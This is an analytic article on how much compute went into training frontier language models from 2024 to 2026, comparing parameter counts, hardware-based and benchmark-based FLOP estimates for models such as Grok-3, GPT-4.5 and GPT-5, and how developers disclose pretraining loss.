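By late 2024, a developer did not need 1.8 trillion parameters to match GPT-4. Models with published sizes are better evidence of this than either estimate. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on an index of many benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

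### Fewer parameters, but not less compute

A developer that halves a model's active parameters and doubles its training tokens uses the same amount of compute. Between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta increased the tokens from 2 trillion to about 15 trillion without reducing the parameters, which raised the compute from 8.4 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Erdil's size estimates also count total parameters, whereas training compute depends on active parameters. GPT-4 reportedly uses only about 276 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters on each token. If GPT-4o is a dense model with 200 billion parameters, its training compute per token would be only about a quarter lower than GPT-4's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if dense, would use more parameters per token than GPT-4.

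The sizes provide a rough check on the compute estimates. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would reach Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. For GPT-4o, a dense model with 200 billion parameters would need 32 trillion tokens to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice as many as Llama, but possible, particularly since OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on images and sound. If GPT-4o used only a quarter of its parameters on each token, however, it would have needed 127 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. In that case, either its compute was lower than estimated or the model was larger than Erdil thought.

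### Four explanations for the smaller sizes

Erdil's leading explanation is the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Every active parameter adds to the cost of serving users for as long as the model is in service. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, nearly 60 times the estimated cost of GPT-4o's final training run, so cutting inference costs by a tenth would have saved almost six times the cost of that run.

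With such a ratio, training a small model for longer makes sense. Developers can also improve small models through distillation. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably done this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Amodei later denied it for Sonnet.

The shift from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to those in DeepMind's Chinchilla study also favoured smaller models. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, instead of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion. This can explain why models grew less than people had expected, but probably not why they shrank after GPT-4. According to the leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 47 tokens per active parameter, already well above the Chinchilla ratio.

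The third explanation is reasoning at the time of use. If a model writes ten hidden tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, its speed and cost per token matter far more. But OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after nearly all the models in question. Reasoning could therefore have affected their size only if developers planned for it well in advance.

The last is synthetic data, which lets a developer put more compute into a model without making it larger. Suppose the model being trained has N parameters, and another model of the same size writes ten candidate texts, of which the developer keeps the best for training. Writing the candidates takes 2N FLOP per token, or 20N for each token kept, and training on that token takes another 6N. The total is 26N, more than four times the usual 6N. An outsider who estimates compute by multiplying parameters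 by tokens would count only the 6N.

None of the four gives a developer a reason to use less training compute. High inference costs are a reason to use more, since extra training can make up for a model's smaller size. In July 2024, Nesov wrote that developers were putting most of their additional compute into making models cheaper to run and only a little into making them more capable.

### What a model on trend would have looked like

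A run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP uses 12 times the compute of GPT-4. If a developer had scaled parameters and tokens equally, as the Chinchilla study recommends, the model would have had about 3.5 times as many active parameters as GPT-4. At GPT-4's price per parameter, it would have cost users around $200 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Newer chips and better software would have lowered that price, but competitors could have used them too.

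Using all the extra compute to train a small model would have avoided the high price but required far more text. A dense model with 200 billion parameters needs 208 trillion tokens to reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers can repeat text or generate more, but each repetition improves the model less.

A company with enough chips therefore had some reason to wait in 2024 and spend its money on better methods. It could also have trained a very large model just to help train smaller ones, and that model would not appear on any list of released models.

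## What happened to training compute once much larger clusters were running?

The compute used in the largest training runs jumped as soon as clusters of up to 100,000 H100s came into use. xAI's Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, probably used five to nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had held the record since December 2023. We would expect such a jump if hardware had been limiting the largest runs. But most developers did not make a similar increase, and OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Hardware therefore explains the maximum size of training runs better than their typical size.

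### Grok-3

The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 combines the likely training time on xAI's 100,000 H100s with two statements from the company, according to *Compute-intensive models*. xAI said that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much as Grok-2. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, these statements alone imply that Grok-3 used more than 3.2 × 10^26. Musk also gave a lower ratio of ten, which would reduce the minimum to 2.1 × 10^26.

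A cluster of 100,000 H100s could have supplied 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP before the release on 17 February, though the schedule was tight. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run would take 135 days. The leading clusters reached that size around September 2024, so a run that began on 1 September would have ended in mid-January, about a month before the release. With FP8 at 35 per cent utilisation, the same run would take 77 days.

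The database labels the estimate "Confident". Even at the low end of the error band for that label, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 would have used three times Epoch AI's figure for Gemini Ultra. The central estimate puts Grok-3 back on the earlier trend, since growth of four to five times a year from GPT-4 would give 3.0 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025.

### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI has better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its total compute. It based the cluster size on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the two ends of its ranges for chips and days give

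40,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (165 × 86,400 seconds) = 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The geometric midpoint is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The ranges for chip count and training time each run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the two are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the total is about 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Training in FP8 would raise all these compute figures by 75%.

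Yet in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, a quarter of the middle hardware estimate. Epoch AI imputed this figure from benchmark scores. If it is right, 63,000 H100s running for 122 days would have averaged about 10 per cent utilisation. At normal utilisation, even the smallest cluster in the range would have finished in 47 days.

The hardware estimate is more believable, although it assumes that OpenAI used the whole cluster for this one run. Epoch AI seems to agree, because its note on another model in the list describes GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale. That description hardly fits a total of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only 1.7 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4o.

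A fourfold error is within the 90 per cent interval from Epoch AI's test of imputation, but near its edge. The direction of the error is more surprising, because Epoch AI expected the method to overestimate the compute of later models, and it appears to have greatly underestimated that of GPT-4.5.

So the estimate from test scores put this model just above the range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, when its true compute was clearly higher. The same method could also have underestimated a 2024 model. If the estimate for GPT-4o were too low by the same factor, the true figure would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even higher than Vladimir Nesov's estimate from hardware. Nothing suggests an error that large, but test scores alone could not rule it out.

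### Why GPT-5 used less

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI gave no total. About 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fit Epoch AI's remark that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another increase of that size would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

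The main reason was post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as o1, to work through a problem before answering. With this approach, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the difference with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. Epoch estimates that the new methods could match the original model's performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This estimate is rough because the data are limited and the effect differs between benchmarks.

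This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had too little time and too little compute for experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which takes longer and costs more when the model is large. Developers also need to prepare suitable tasks and test the methods first. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and some people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since November 2023.

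Figures that OpenAI released later support the argument about post-training. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token before any post-training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Anthropic then compared these losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses figures from a Chinese account of that comparison, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

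| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four, as its larger run would suggest. But o3 scored far higher, even though it started from a model that predicted text hardly better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's later models also lacked a stronger base model for some time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. The comparison with GPT-4 may be inaccurate because OpenAI later changed how it splits text into tokens.

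### Objections to this account

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You put more weight on hardware. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Using around half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, when OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments. At the time, xAI's Memphis site was probably the only one large enough for such a run.

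That is a good reason for OpenAI not to have attempted 10^27 FLOP, but it cannot explain why OpenAI did a smaller run than its previous one. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Repeating GPT-4.5's run on 63,000 H100s would have taken about a sixth of them. OpenAI evidently preferred to use those chips for something else.

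Another possible reason is the cost of serving a large model. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 or an unreleased model generated some of GPT-5's training data, counting that model's training compute toward GPT-5's total could make the total higher than GPT-4.5's.

The loss figures show that GPT-4.5's extra pretraining compute did improve its predictions, but OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve what users noticed. Someone who saw only the test scores could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stopped helping, since a run several times larger seemed to have achieved very little. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

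Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI still increased its spending on compute for research and training, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. More of it went into experiments and less into the final training run of its main model.

### The rest of 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for language models that developers released or announced in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
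|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 46 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 15 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 (26 from hardware) | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 | High-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 | Low-precision |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 | High-precision |

The range of training compute had widened from a factor of five to a factor of about 40, but only because a few models had used more compute than before. The four models that used the least would fit almost exactly into the range of 2023 and 2024.

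The figure for Claude Opus 4 is little more than a guess. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and that Opus 4 must have used more because it was larger and newer. It gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The listed figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is higher than the range's geometric mean of 1.0 × 10^26.

Llama 4 Behemoth is a better test of the hardware explanation. Its estimated training compute of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is based on its parameter count and dataset size, and is preliminary because Meta was still training the model. Meta had assembled a cluster of 129,000 H100s, which could do that much computation in about 12 days at 40 per cent utilisation, yet it planned a run only a third larger than the one for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI, Behemoth did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

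### Capacity in 2025 and 2026

Lee calculated that, with 16-bit numbers, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by December 2025. That is 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, slightly more than all of Grok-3's training. In 120 days the site could do 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 90 times GPT-4's total. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice this capacity by the end of 2026.

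The developers' total computing power grew just as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic probably had at least a million by then. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, which had grown to the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

Chips were still scarce even after the larger clusters were running. According to Epoch AI, the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 because demand for the models was growing so fast. A developer with enough connected chips for a very large training run still had to take them from customers or other research.

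### The models of 2026

The highest training compute figure for a 2026 model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 calculations for its training, about 50 million times the 18 quintillion needed for GPT-1. Multiplying the last two figures gives 9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. If that is right, Epoch AI correctly forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

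The increase is still modest for the time that had passed. Grok-3 had reached half that total 20 months before the Times published its numbers in October 2026. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-4 would have reached 3 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP by then. The Atlanta site could have done 9 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so the size of the largest data centre does not explain the shortfall. This comparison could be missing a larger model, though, because Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025.

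Anthropic has given the clearest evidence that a leading model can be trained with much less compute. In December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 limit includes post-training.

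A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Anthropic could therefore have trained far larger models than most of those it released. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, credits better algorithms, according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, but would still need vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

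"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. But the statement did lead Nesov to revise an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series, from 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter to 450 billion and 60. By the rule of thumb, the old and new assumptions give

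6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

One sentence from the developer thus reduced a careful outsider's estimate to a quarter of its original value. It also casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Claude Opus 4, although that model dates from 2025, and on Epoch AI's projection that around 30 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

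### What the developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish more about pretraining than they did in 2024, but most of what they publish is about loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki's article with Anthropic's own loss curve. Both want measures that could help companies agree on when to slow down. Google had not published a comparable curve by early December 2026, despite calls to do so.

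Loss is a poor guide to compute, because it also falls when methods or data improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The faster decline began soon after much larger data centres opened, which fits the explanation that more hardware caused it. But Anthropic's loss also fell quickly in 2026, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, according to 机器之心. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their values are not comparable, and neither company's chart shows how many FLOP went into each model.
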